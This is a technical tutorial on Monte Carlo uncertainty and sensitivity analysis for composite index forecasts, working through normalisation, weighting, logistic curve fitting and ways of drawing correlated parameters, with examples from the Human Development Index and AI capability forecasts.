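# Monte Carlo uncertainty and sensitivity analysis for composite index forecasts

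## What a composite index forecast is and why its uncertainty has to be calculated

A composite index combines measurements of different things into one number. An analyst converts each measurement to a common scale and then averages them, usually with weights. Probably the best known is the Human Development Index (HDI), in which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) combines health, education and income. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) uses another, the United Nations' technology achievement index, as its test case. A composite index forecast estimates such an index for a future year. The estimate is uncertain because every input to it is uncertain. In a Monte Carlo analysis, a computer recalculates the index thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from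 their plausible values, and the analyst examines how much the results vary and which inputs cause the variation.

UNDP published a forecast of this kind on 1 December 2026. According to its *Human Development Report 2026*, at the current pace the world would reach "very high" human development, an HDI of 0.800, around 2060 instead of around 2030. The global index rose by only 0.001 in 2025. According to UNDP's accompanying press release, *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns* (2026), that was one fifth of the average yearly rise between 1999 and 2019.

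Much of the thirty-year shift comes from dividing by a small number. To simplify UNDP's projection, suppose the index still has to rise by 0.035. At 0.005 a year that takes 7 years, and at 0.001 a year it takes 35. But 0.001 appears to be rounded to three decimals. If so, the true annual rise could be anywhere between 0.0005 and 0.0015, and the wait could be anywhere between 23 and 70 years, even if the pace stays constant.

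### From measurements to one number

To forecast an index, an analyst starts with past measurements of each component, or quantity that enters the index. The analyst fits a curve to them by choosing the numbers in a formula (its parameters) so that the curve runs as close as possible to the data. The height of the curve in the future year is the component's forecast value. This value is still in the component's own unit, such as years of life or dollars of income, and a sum of years and dollars is meaningless. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* warns analysts to "avoid adding up apples and oranges". The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published this handbook in 2008, and it is the standard manual of the field.

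Normalisation removes the units. In the min-max method the analyst chooses two values called goalposts, a lower one $L$ and an upper one $G$, and converts a component value $x$ into a score $s$ between 0 and 100:

$$s = 100 \times \frac{x - L}{G - L}$$

A value at the lower goalpost scores 0 and a value at the upper one scores 100. The main alternative is standardisation, which produces a z-score:

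$$z = \frac{x - m}{d}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the component over all the countries in the comparison and $d$ is its standard deviation, a measure of spread defined below. A country with $z = 1$ lies one standard deviation above the mean. With fixed goalposts, an analyst can forecast one country's score alone, but forecasting its z-score also requires a forecast for every other country, because the future mean and standard deviation depend on all of them.

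Goalposts come from judgement and sometimes from forecasts. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set the goalposts for life expectancy at 20 and 85 years. UNDP chose the lower one because life expectancy did not fall below 20 in any country during the 20th century, and the upper one is an "aspirational target". For adults' average years of schooling, the upper goalpost is 15, which was the projected maximum for 2025. Countries can exceed an upper goalpost. In 2023, nine countries had incomes per person above UNDP's upper goalpost of $75,000, and under UNDP's rule the excess adds nothing to their HDI.

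UNDP's worked example for Benin in 2023 shows how much a score can depend on normalisation. Income per person was $3,806, and the goalposts are $100 and $75,000. UNDP takes logarithms of all three figures before applying the min-max formula, reasoning that each additional dollar does less to expand what people can do. This gives Benin an income score of 0.550 on the HDI's scale of 0 to 1. Without the logarithms, the same formula and data would give 0.049.

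The last step is aggregation, the combining of the scores into one number. Each score $s_i$ gets a weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1. The usual choice is the weighted arithmetic average:

$$I = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n$$

The weighted geometric average multiplies instead of adding:

$$I = s_1^{w_1} \times s_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times s_n^{w_n}$$

In an arithmetic average, a high score on one component fully makes up for a low score on another. A geometric average is lower than the arithmetic average when the scores are unequal. With equal weights, scores of 90 and 10 have an arithmetic average of 50 and a geometric average of 30. UNDP uses both methods. It averages its two schooling scores arithmetically, because it accepts that one can substitute for the other, and then takes the geometric average of health, education and income. Benin's three scores of 0.628, 0.396 and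 0.550 give an HDI of 0.515, while their arithmetic average would be 0.525. That difference is small for one country, but it is ten times the amount by which the world's HDI rose in 2025.

No measurement can settle what the weights should be. The European Commission and the OECD call them "essentially value judgements", and this includes equal weights, which treat all components as worth the same. Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2005), in *Tools for Composite Indicators Building*, warn that people can manipulate an index through its subjective choices, from the selection of components to the weights. They recommend uncertainty and sensitivity analysis partly for that reason. These choices also make an index uncertain when it involves no forecast. For example, *How liveable are London's 15-minute neighbourhoods?* (2025), which scored 399 areas of London, tested its index by switching at random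 between four normalisation methods and between different selections of data. A forecast has all of this uncertainty as well as uncertainty about the curve.

### An example with two components

In an invented example, an analyst wants to know the value of an index in year 15. The index has two components, A and B. Component A is the number of devices per 100 people. It resembles active mobile-broadband subscriptions per 100 inhabitants, one of the ten indicators in the ICT Development Index of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) (*Measuring digital development*, 2026).

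The analyst has data on A up to about year 10 and has fitted a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that often describes the spread of a new product:

$$x = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $t$ is the year, and $K$ is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens out. The midpoint $t_0$ is the year in which the curve reaches half the ceiling, and $r$ is the growth rate. The best-fitting values are $K = 80$, $r = 0.4$ and $t_0 = 10$. While the curve is far below the ceiling, a rate of 0.4 means growth of about 49% a year.

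For year 15 the exponent is $-0.4 \times 5 = -2$, and $e^{-2}$ is 0.135, so $x = 80/1.135 = 70.5$ devices per 100 people. The lower goalpost is 0, which shortens the min-max formula to $100x/G$. The upper goalpost $G$ lies somewhere between 80 and 100, and with the middle value of 90 the score of A is 78.3. Component B arrives already normalised, with a forecast score of 60. The weight $w$ on A lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and B gets the rest. With $w = 0.5$ the index is

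$$I = 0.5 \times 78.3 + 0.5 \times 60 = 69.1$$

A geometric average would give 68.5. The example is fictitious, so it has no true answer to check against, and all later figures for it are approximations calculated by hand, not by a program.

The ceiling of 80 is the weak point. Even if growth follows a logistic curve, the analyst has to extrapolate the ceiling from the first half of the curve, because the data stop near the midpoint, when A was about 40. The goalpost and the weight are uncertain because somebody still has to choose them. Real indices, such as ITU's ICT Development Index, have this problem too. ITU's member states approved the index's current method in 2023 for four years. The 2026 edition is the last to use it, and a revision is under way, so anyone forecasting the index for 2030 has to do so before its formula has been written.

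### Putting numbers on the doubt

A probability distribution describes which values a quantity can take and how likely each range of values is. Its standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the mean, and its variance is the standard deviation squared. If B follows the bell-shaped normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 6, it has about a 68% chance of lying between 54 and 66, and its variance is 36. Variance is less intuitive than standard deviation, but it is convenient because the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances.

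A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of the distribution lies. The 2.5th percentile of B is 48.2 and the 97.5th is 71.8. The range between them is the 95% interval, and B has a 95% probability of falling within it.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. The European Commission and the OECD report a correlation of 0.88 in 2003 between two indicators in an e-business index, the share of firms that used the internet and the share that had a website. Independent quantities have a correlation of 0, and knowing one gives no information about the other. In the example, B is independent of everything that determines A.

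With these terms, the uncertainty of the example fits into a small table.

| Input | Meaning | Central value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ | ceiling of A, devices per 100 people | 80 | standard deviation 10 |
| $r$ | growth rate of A, per year | 0.4 | standard deviation 0.05 |
| $t_0$ | midpoint of A's curve, year | 10 | standard deviation 1 |
| $G$ | upper goalpost for A | 90 | between 80 and 100 |
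| $B$ | score of B | 60 | standard deviation 6 |
| $w$ | weight on A | 0.5 | between 0.4 and 0.6 |

One way to get a range from this table is to move every input in the unfavourable direction at once, then every input in the favourable direction. If $K$, $r$, $t_0$ and $B$ each move by one standard deviation and $G$ and $w$ go to their limits, the index runs from 54.9 to 89.6, a range of nearly 35 points with no probability attached. If the four inputs with standard deviations are independent and normal, the chance that all four miss on the unfavourable side by at least one standard deviation is about 1 in 1,600, even before considering $G$ and $w$. The favourable case also gives A a score of 105, above the top of the scale, so the analyst needs a rule for such scores, as UNDP has for income.

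There is also no simple formula for the spread. We could add the inputs' variances if the index were a sum of independent inputs, but it is calculated by dividing $K$ by an expression that contains $r$ and $t_0$, dividing the result by $G$, and multiplying by $w$.

### Drawing the inputs at random

Monte Carlo sampling avoids the algebra. The computer draws one value for each uncertain input from its distribution, calculates the index from those values exactly as if they were certain, stores the result and starts again. One such round is an iteration. Here are two possible iterations next to the central calculation:

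| | $K$ | $r$ | $t_0$ | $G$ | $B$ | $w$ | Devices per 100 people | Score of A | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central values | 80 | 0.40 | 10.0 | 90 | 60 | 0.50 | 70.5 | 78.3 | 69.1 |
| One draw | 86 | 0.37 | 10.6 | 93 | 57 | 0.46 | 71.9 | 77.3 | 66.3 |
| Another draw | 73 | 0.44 | 9.5 | 84 | 65 | 0.53 | 67.0 | 79.8 | 72.8 |

The last row has the fewest devices but the highest score for A, because its goalpost is low. Random draws produce combinations like this, which are hard to foresee. After several thousand iterations, the stored index values form a distribution, and the analyst can read percentiles from it.

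Monte Carlo analysis rests on the same idea in every field. *Physics-Derived Natural Coordinates for Fast Uncertainty Propagation in Multilayer Thermoreflectance* (2026), a paper on measuring the thermal properties of layered materials, describes it as treating the known inputs as random variables instead of exact constants. According to the paper, the method can handle nonlinear models, inputs whose effects are entangled, and results that do not follow a bell curve, but it requires a lot of computation in that application because every iteration needs a complete new curve fit. Composite indices require little computation by comparison. In the chapter *Sensitivity analysis* of the guide to COINr, a software package for building such indices, 100 recalculations of an index with 49 indicators and 51 countries took 37 seconds, and the two-component example is far smaller.

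That chapter also separates two tasks that people often confuse. Uncertainty analysis measures how widely the output varies, given the uncertainty of the inputs. Sensitivity analysis comes next and measures how much each uncertain input contributes to that variation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a forecasting paper from October 2026, does both. It uses a model with six uncertain inputs to examine whether progress in AI could begin to accelerate itself. Its uncertainty analysis gives the share of random draws in which the acceleration happens. Its sensitivity analysis then calculates how much of the variance in that yes-or-no outcome each input accounts for, to show where more research would help most.

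For the example, the uncertainty analysis has to show how wide the 95% interval around 69.1 is. A user should also want to know whether a second run with new random numbers would give a visibly different interval. If there is only enough money to improve the estimate of one input, the user also needs to know whether spending it on the ceiling of A or on the forecast of B would reduce the uncertainty more.

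## Choosing distributions for the parameters of a fitted curve

Three of the six uncertain inputs in the example, the ceiling $K$, the growth rate $r$ and the midpoint $t_0$, come from one fit to one data series, so their errors are related. If the true ceiling is higher than 80, the true midpoint is probably later than year 10, because a curve with a higher ceiling and the same midpoint would run above the data. The computer should therefore draw the three values together from a joint distribution, which gives the probabilities of combinations of values and can't be specified by three separate standard deviations alone.

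An analyst can get a joint distribution for the parameters from the covariance matrix of the fit, from refits to resampled data, from the likelihood, or from a Bayesian analysis. These methods usually give similar distributions when the data cover most of the curve. When the data cover only the early part, the distributions can differ a lot, mainly in the values they give for the ceiling.

### Why early data contain so little about the ceiling

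On a logistic curve with ceiling $K$, the relative growth per year at level $x$ is $r(1 - x/K)$. Suppose $r$ is 0.4 and there are 4 devices per 100 people. The relative growth is then 0.38 with a ceiling of 80 and 0.39 with a ceiling of 160, a difference too small to detect in any ordinary data series. At 40 devices per 100 people, the two figures are 0.20 and 0.30, which are much easier to tell apart.

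In its early part the logistic curve is almost the exponential curve $K e^{-r t_0} e^{rt}$. Data from this part determine $r$ and the product $K e^{-r t_0}$, but they hardly separate $K$ from $t_0$. If we double the ceiling and move the midpoint back by $\ln 2 / r = 1.73$ years, the product stays the same:

| Year | Devices per 100 people, $K = 80$, $t_0 = 10$ | Devices per 100 people, $K = 160$, $t_0 = 11.73$ |
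|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 13.4 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 53.3 |
| 15 | 70.5 | 125.9 |

An analyst with data up to year 4 would have to distinguish 6.7 from 6.9 to choose between two forecasts that differ by 55 devices. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, calls it "hopeless" to infer the ceiling from the left tail alone, even if one assumes logistic growth.

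*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) plots the fitting error for many combinations of ceiling and midpoint as more data come in. At first, a vast range of combinations fit equally well. The good combinations then shrink to a narrow band, along which a higher ceiling goes with a later midpoint, and eventually a single best combination stands out. The paper also cites a study in which early data were informative about the growth rate but hardly at all about the ceiling, while the reverse was true of data from after the midpoint.

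This also happens with real data. Rolls (2020) refitted the forest growth curves behind a published estimate of payback periods. The uncertainty was confined to slow-growing forests whose data ended before the trees reached maturity, but the published headline figures still depended heavily on how the curves were fitted. Bentley, Garnett and colleagues (2013) fitted another kind of S-shaped curve and printed "n.d." instead of an error for any parameter that hardly affected the fit. This is honest, but it doesn't provide a distribution from which to draw random values.

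### How far off an estimated ceiling can be

Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured the problem by simulation. They generated artificial data along logistic curves, added random errors, fitted new curves and compared the fitted parameters with the true ones. According to extracts from Modis's 1992 book in *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), they varied the number of data points, the size of the errors and the part of the curve the data covered. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) summarises the study, which used about 35,000 fits and gives look-up tables for the uncertainty of all three parameters. The study's rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling will be within 20% of the estimate with 90% confidence.

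*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the same rule with 95% confidence and mentions 40,000 fits. The 1994 abstract and the 1992 book give 90%, so 90% is the safer figure. In the example, the data cover about half of the curve. Twenty percent of 80 is 16, and a normal distribution with 90% of its probability within 16 of the mean has a standard deviation of 9.7. The example's standard deviation of 10 is therefore about what the rule implies for data with errors of up to 10%.

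The rule only holds if growth is logistic, because Debecker and Modis generated all their data from logistic curves. It also requires the analyst to know the error of each data point. Modis admits that this is usually a rough estimate, and found old figures on AIDS in the United States restated by up to 80% ten years later. His own forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. He correctly replied to critics that this was within the expected error, but one forecast cannot show whether 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time.

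Sandberg and colleagues ran a smaller simulation under harder conditions. The true curve had a ceiling of 1, and they took five points from before the midpoint, with errors of standard deviation 0.05. These errors are large compared with the data, since the points rise from below 1% of the ceiling to only 27%. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they treated the growth rate as known, it averaged 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.19. They conclude that knowing the growth rate helps. But they started by assuming that all ceilings between 0 and 2 were equally likely. The mean of that range is 1, so completely uninformative data would also have given the right answer on average. They add that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger than these averages suggest.

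Fitted curves also tend to flatten too early and too low, as Modis warns, and *Forecasting* (2020) adds that larger errors in the data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues observe that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level. They suggest treating an estimate from before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect growth to slow abruptly. The example fits this pattern, since its last observation is about 40 and its estimated ceiling is 80. Modis suggests fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. This raises the central estimate but does not produce a distribution for the ceiling.

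A curve that fits past data closely can still give a misleading forecast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each system's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, at which the system succeeds half of the time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 systems, the last from November 2025, and estimated its midpoint as 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve, but the comparison is uneven because METR had fitted its curve to logarithms. When Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reproduced METR's plot with systems up to May 2026, it still showed an exponential increase. Ge and colleagues said that they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, and the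 later data showed that their own midpoint estimate was fragile too.

### Drawing from the covariance matrix

Most fitting programs use nonlinear least squares, which finds the parameter values with the smallest sum of squared residuals. A residual is the distance between a data point and the curve. These programs can usually also report an approximate covariance matrix:

$$C = s^2 (J^\top J)^{-1}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{\text{sum of squared residuals}}{n - p}$$

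Here $n$ is the number of data points and $p$ is the number of parameters, which is 3 for the logistic curve. $J$ has a row for each data point and a column for each parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the curve's value at that point changes with that parameter. A parameter that hardly affects the curve in the years with data gets a large variance. Two parameters that affect it in nearly the same pattern have strongly correlated errors. Notes from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL) give the same formula for a linear model, where it is exact under the usual assumptions. For a nonlinear curve, it is an approximation that holds near the best fit.

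In the example, suppose that the correlations are −0.7 between $K$ and $r$, +0.8 between $K$ and $t_0$, and −0.6 between $r$ and $t_0$. The first of these agrees with Modis, who found that slower growth goes with a higher ceiling. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so with the parameters in the order $K$, $r$, $t_0$ the matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & -0.35 & 8 \\ -0.35 & 0.0025 & -0.03 \\ 8 & -0.03 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

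To draw from a multivariate normal distribution with this matrix, the computer first finds a matrix $L$ that has only zeros above its diagonal and satisfies $LL^\top = C$. This is the Cholesky decomposition. It then draws three independent numbers $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplies them by $L$ and adds the best-fitting values:

$$K = 80 + 10 z_1$$
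$$r = 0.4 + 0.05\,(-0.7 z_1 + 0.714 z_2)$$
$$t_0 = 10 + 0.8 z_1 - 0.056 z_2 + 0.597 z_3$$

The parameters are correlated because all three lines contain $z_1$. When $z_1$ is positive, the ceiling is high, growth tends to be slow and the midpoint tends to be late.

Suppose the computer draws 1.2, −0.5 and 0.3. With correlated parameters, $K$ is 92, $r$ is 0.340 and $t_0$ is 11.17, and the forecast for year 15 is 72.4 devices. That is only 1.9 devices above the best fit's forecast, although the ceiling is much higher. If the parameters were drawn independently, the same three numbers would give the same $K$, but an $r$ of 0.375, a $t_0$ of 10.3 and a forecast of 78.5 devices.

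Analysts who fill in correlations by hand can create an impossible matrix. If the correlation between $r$ and $t_0$ were +0.6 and the other two stayed the same, no three quantities could have all three correlations, and the Cholesky decomposition would fail.

### How the errors combine in the forecast

The variance of the forecast can also be approximated without any random draws. Let $g$ be the list of derivatives of the forecast with respect to each parameter, at the best-fitting values. Then

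$$\text{Var}(x) \approx g^\top C g$$

For year 15 the derivatives are 0.881 for $K$, 42.0 for $r$ and −3.36 for $t_0$. Multiplying each by its parameter's standard deviation shows how far one standard deviation moves $x$: 8.81 devices for $K$, 2.10 for $r$ and −3.36 for $t_0$. If the parameters were independent, we could add the squares:

$$8.81^2 + 2.10^2 + 3.36^2 = 93.3$$

Without correlations, the standard deviation would be 9.7, the square root of the variance. With correlations, each pair of parameters adds a term equal to twice the correlation times the two movements. The terms are −25.9 for $K$ and $r$, −47.4 for $K$ and $t_0$, and +8.5 for $r$ and $t_0$. Together they reduce the variance to 28.5 and the standard deviation to 5.3. The approximate 95% interval for the number of devices shrinks from 52–89 to 60–81. With the goalpost at 90 and the weight at 0.5, the curve contributes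 a standard deviation of 3.0 to the index instead of 5.4. This also affects how the inputs rank in a sensitivity analysis.

This formula treats the curve as a straight line in its parameters. For the correlated draw above, the straight-line version gives 74.6 devices, while the curve gives 72.4. A Monte Carlo analysis calculates every forecast from the curve itself, so it doesn't need this approximation, but the formula is a useful check on the program. If the standard deviations from the formula and the simulation are far apart, either the program contains a mistake or the curve bends too much for the formula.

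The correlations narrow the forecast because all plausible curves have to pass near the same data. A higher ceiling raises the curve and a later midpoint lowers it, so the two errors can offset each other in the years with data. Five years later they still partly offset each other. Much later they cannot, because by then the curve has flattened and only the ceiling matters:

| Year | Best-fitting value | Standard deviation, independent draws | Standard deviation, correlated draws |
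|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.0 | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 70.5 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 78.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 25 | 79.8 | 10.0 | 9.8 |

In the row for year 10, independent draws spread the curve from about 22 to 58 devices, even though the analyst measured about 40 that year. Plotting a hundred drawn curves over the data makes this mistake obvious.

Drawing a parameter independently of a variable it is related to can bias the central result as well as its interval. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index for AI services that adjusts for each model's capability, which is uncertain. Zhu drew plausible capabilities using benchmark scores but not prices. With these draws, the relationship between price and capability was 0.61 times as strong as with the point estimates. The logarithm of the index fell by 0.51 a year, compared with 0.63 to 0.79 under another correction for the same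 uncertainty.

Some analyses don't use the covariance matrix. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted a sum of logistic curves to the cumulative number of notable AI systems. They calculated confidence intervals for their predictions with a formula for straight lines, which uses the residual variance, the number of observations and the distance of the forecast year from the average year. The formula doesn't include the fitted ceilings or their errors, so the intervals omit what is probably the largest uncertainty in the forecast.

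### When normal draws go wrong

The usual covariance matrix assumes that the curve has the right form and that the errors of the data points are independent and about equally large. Normal draws also assume that the uncertainty is symmetric around the best fit, and any of these assumptions can be wrong.

With few data points, the residual variance $s^2$ is uncertain. The t-distribution accounts for this uncertainty. If the example has ten annual observations, fitting the three parameters leaves seven degrees of freedom, and the 95% interval extends 2.36 standard deviations on each side instead of 1.96, which makes it about a fifth wider. A program can draw from the multivariate t-distribution by dividing each set of normal deviations by $\sqrt{q/7}$, where $q$ is a random draw from the chi-squared distribution with seven degrees of freedom. Using the t-distribution does not correct errors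 from the straight-line approximation, which are often the bigger problem with short series.

Autocorrelation means that the errors of neighbouring years resemble each other. Device counts are likely to have it, because a survey that misses a device one year will often miss it again the next. Ten such observations contain less information than ten independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors, halving with each further year of separation, triples the variance of the average of a long series and multiplies its standard deviation by 1.7. The effect on curve parameters depends on the curve, but the usual covariance matrix typically understates their uncertainty too. An analyst should plot the residuals in time order and look for long runs above or below zero.

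Grouped data cause the same problem. METR's original method fits a separate logistic curve for each AI system, relating its chance of success to the length of the task. Without weights, this in effect treats all attempts as independent, which Nguyen and Fithian call "certainly wrong". The 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks, and systems attempt the same task repeatedly. Nguyen and Fithian note that this doesn't necessarily make the fitted curves wrong. But a standard error calculated as if the attempts were independent will be too small.

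A normal distribution can also produce impossible values. In the example the ceiling is eight standard deviations above zero, so negative draws almost never occur. If its standard deviation were 50 instead of 10, about 5% of the draws would be negative and 21% would be below the 40 devices already in use. Analysts usually avoid this by fitting $\ln K$ and $\ln r$ instead of $K$ and $r$, drawing the logarithms from a normal distribution and converting them back. The best-fitting curve stays the same, but all draws are positive and the interval becomes lopsided. With a standard deviation of 0.125 for $\ln K$, the 95% interval for the ceiling runs from 63 to 102 instead of 60 to 100. To keep the ceiling above the current level of 40, the analyst can fit $\ln(K - 40)$ instead, provided the level cannot fall and 40 is not a measurement error.

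*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a log-normal distribution for a published growth rate. METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. This corresponds to a growth rate of 1.93 a year, with an interval of 1.57 to 2.36. The upper limit is further from 1.93 than the lower one, but on a logarithmic scale the distances are almost equal. The standard deviation of the logarithm is

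$$\frac{\ln(2.36/1.57)}{2 \times 1.96} = 0.104$$

and each draw is $1.93\,e^{0.104z}$. For the whole period from 2019 to 2025, however, the doubling time was 196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223. The two intervals do not even overlap, so the choice of starting year matters more here than the statistical error of either fit.

### Bootstrap, profile likelihood and Bayesian posterior

The bootstrap replaces the formula for the covariance matrix with repeated fitting. The analyst fits the curve, collects the residuals, adds randomly chosen residuals back to the fitted values to make a new data set, and fits the curve again. Repeating this a thousand times gives a thousand sets of $K$, $r$ and $t_0$. The Monte Carlo analysis can use one complete set per iteration, which automatically preserves the correlations between the parameters and any skew in their distributions.

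Resampling residuals assumes that any residual could have occurred in any year. If the errors are autocorrelated, the analyst should resample blocks of consecutive residuals, but ten observations contain few separate blocks. Another version resamples the data points. With ten points, a new data set has a 35% chance of lacking the latest point, which is often the most informative one about the ceiling. The analyst also has to decide how to handle fits that fail because the estimated ceiling grows without limit. Discarding them removes the cases in which the data are compatible with a very high ceiling, so the interval becomes too narrow. The analyst should report how many fits failed.

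A related test adds artificial errors of a chosen size. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) made 1,000 data sets at each of four error levels, from 1% to 20%, for several growth curves. It found that the epidemic data it used were sufficient to estimate the parameters reliably, so the parameters of S-curves can sometimes be estimated well. But this test measures only the effect of noise and cannot show whether the epidemic followed a different curve.

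Profile likelihood examines one parameter at a time. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, or their probability density if the measurements are continuous, for given parameter values. The analyst fixes the ceiling at 70, finds the $r$ and $t_0$ that maximize the likelihood, records its logarithm, and repeats this for 75, 80, 85 and other values. The approximate 95% interval contains all ceilings for which this logarithm is within 1.92 of its maximum. Unlike an interval based on the covariance matrix, this one can be lopsided or have no upper limit. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2021) describes such open-ended regions as a sign that the data cannot determine the parameters in practice. The covariance matrix may still give a finite standard deviation then, because it depends only on the shape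 of the likelihood near its maximum.

A profile assumes that the model of the errors is correct, and its threshold of 1.92 is reliable only with enough data. Like other intervals for single parameters, it also does not provide a joint distribution to draw from. For example, *Quis pendit ipsa pretia* (2011), a forecast of Facebook's users, calculated one-sided 80% and 95% limits for the ceiling. These limits can define scenarios, but they do not show which growth rate belongs with which ceiling. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) proposes an index of how wide such intervals are on a logarithmic scale, and warns that the index does not replace a full analysis of whether the data can determine the parameters.

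A Bayesian analysis gives a joint distribution for the parameters. The analyst chooses a prior distribution, which describes which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. Multiplying it by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior distribution. Programs usually sample from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples each region of parameter values in proportion to its posterior probability. As with the bootstrap, each stored combination of parameters can serve as one draw for the index. The prior can exclude negative values, and the likelihood can allow for autocorrelated errors.

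Bayesian fitting is weak when the data do not determine the curve's ceiling, because the prior then largely determines it. In 2020, *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* forecast a final total of 1,760,569 cases in the United States, the mean of a posterior distribution. The country went on to report tens of millions. Sandberg and colleagues list this paper among those that explicitly accounted for the fitting problems but still produced forecasts that were too optimistic. A posterior covers only the curves in the model, and this model did not include later waves.

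An analyst can test the influence of the prior by doubling the highest ceiling it allows. If the forecast for year 15 hardly changes, the data determine it well enough. If it changes a lot, the analyst needs separate evidence for the prior, such as the levels at which device numbers flattened out in countries that adopted the product earlier. In the example, where the data stop at the midpoint, a posterior with such a prior is probably the best choice. The covariance matrix would be enough if the data extended well past the bend and the residuals looked independent.

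### The curve and the measurements around it

All these draws describe uncertainty about the curve, but next year's measurement will not lie exactly on the curve, even if the parameters are perfectly right. Suppose the measurements scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 3 devices. If this scatter is independent of the errors in the parameters, the variances add up:

$$\sqrt{28.5 + 3^2} = 6.1$$

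The 95% interval for a measurement in year 15 therefore extends about 12 devices on each side, compared with 10.5 for the curve alone. More data would narrow the interval for the curve but would not reduce the scatter.

The right interval depends on what the analyst is forecasting. Institutions calculate published indices from measured values, so a forecast of the published figure should include the scatter. To do this, the program adds a random residual to the curve value in each iteration. A forecast of the underlying level should exclude the scatter if it is mostly measurement error, but include it if it consists of real fluctuations, such as a dip when a recession delays purchases.

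Autocorrelated scatter also affects the centre of a short-term forecast. If the last measurement was 3 devices above the curve and 70% of a deviation carries over from each year to the next, the expected deviation is 2.1 devices after one year and 0.5 after five. For year 15, the analyst can therefore draw the scatter almost as if the last measurement had been on the curve.

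## Choosing distributions for normalisation limits, weights and method choices

People choose the goalpost $G$ and the weight $w$ rather than estimating them from a curve fit, so there is no covariance matrix from which to draw them. The analyst has to find out whether the choice is already settled and, if not, how much it could vary. Some goalposts need no distribution, while others depend on the simulated data, so the analyst has to recalculate them in every iteration.

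### Goalposts by origin

| Origin of the goalpost | Example | What the program does in each iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | UNDP's 20 and 85 years for life expectancy | keeps it fixed, unless the rules may change before the forecast year |
| Lowest or highest observed value | the leading country's number of devices | recalculates it from the simulated values |
| Expert target | a number of devices that a panel considers sufficient | draws it from a distribution until the panel has decided |
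| Mean and standard deviation of all countries | z-scores | recalculates both from the simulated values |

An analyst forecasting the HDI under the current rules should keep the upper goalpost for life expectancy at 85, even if they would prefer 90, because UNDP will use 85. They can't hold the goalposts fixed in the same way when forecasting ITU's index for 2030, because ITU is revising the method.

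In a forecast, the observed maximum is uncertain and tends to be higher than the highest central forecast. Suppose ten countries each have a central forecast of 90 devices per 100 people, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 5. The highest of the ten simulated values averages 97.7. If the analyst fixes the goalpost at 90, the countries score 100 on average (before any cut-off), when they should score about 92. If the analyst instead recalculates the maximum in every iteration, a country far ahead of the others always scores 100, however uncertain its number of devices is.

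The same goes for z-scores. A country with a value of 70 has a z-score of 1 if the mean is 60 and the standard deviation is 10. If a shared error raises every country's value by 5, the mean also rises by 5 and the country's z-score is still 1. A program that kept the old mean would give it 1.5. Drawing the mean from a separate distribution would also be a mistake, because the mean wouldn't match the simulated countries. COINr avoids both mistakes by rebuilding the index in each iteration, as the chapter *Sensitivity analysis* in its guide explains.

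### Shared goalposts and scores above 100

When several years or components share a goalpost, the program should draw it once per iteration and use that value for all of them. In the example, A's central score rises by 9.0 points, from 78.3 in year 15 to 87.3 in year 20. If $G$ is uniform between 80 and 100 and both years use the same draw, uncertainty in the goalpost gives this rise a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. If each year has a separate draw, the standard deviation is 7.5 points, and A's score would fall in 13% of iterations even with the number of devices held at its central forecast in both years.

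Sharing a goalpost makes a change over time more certain, but it makes an average of several components less certain. If two equally weighted components both had A's score and shared its goalpost, uncertainty in $G$ would give the index a standard deviation of 5.0. With two independent goalposts, the standard deviation would be 3.5, because a high value of one would often offset a low value of the other. In its guide to Monte Carlo methods for measurement, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008) notes that analysts can sometimes remove dependence between inputs by expressing them through more fundamental, independent ones. Analysts can do this here by drawing $G$ once and calculating all the scores from it.

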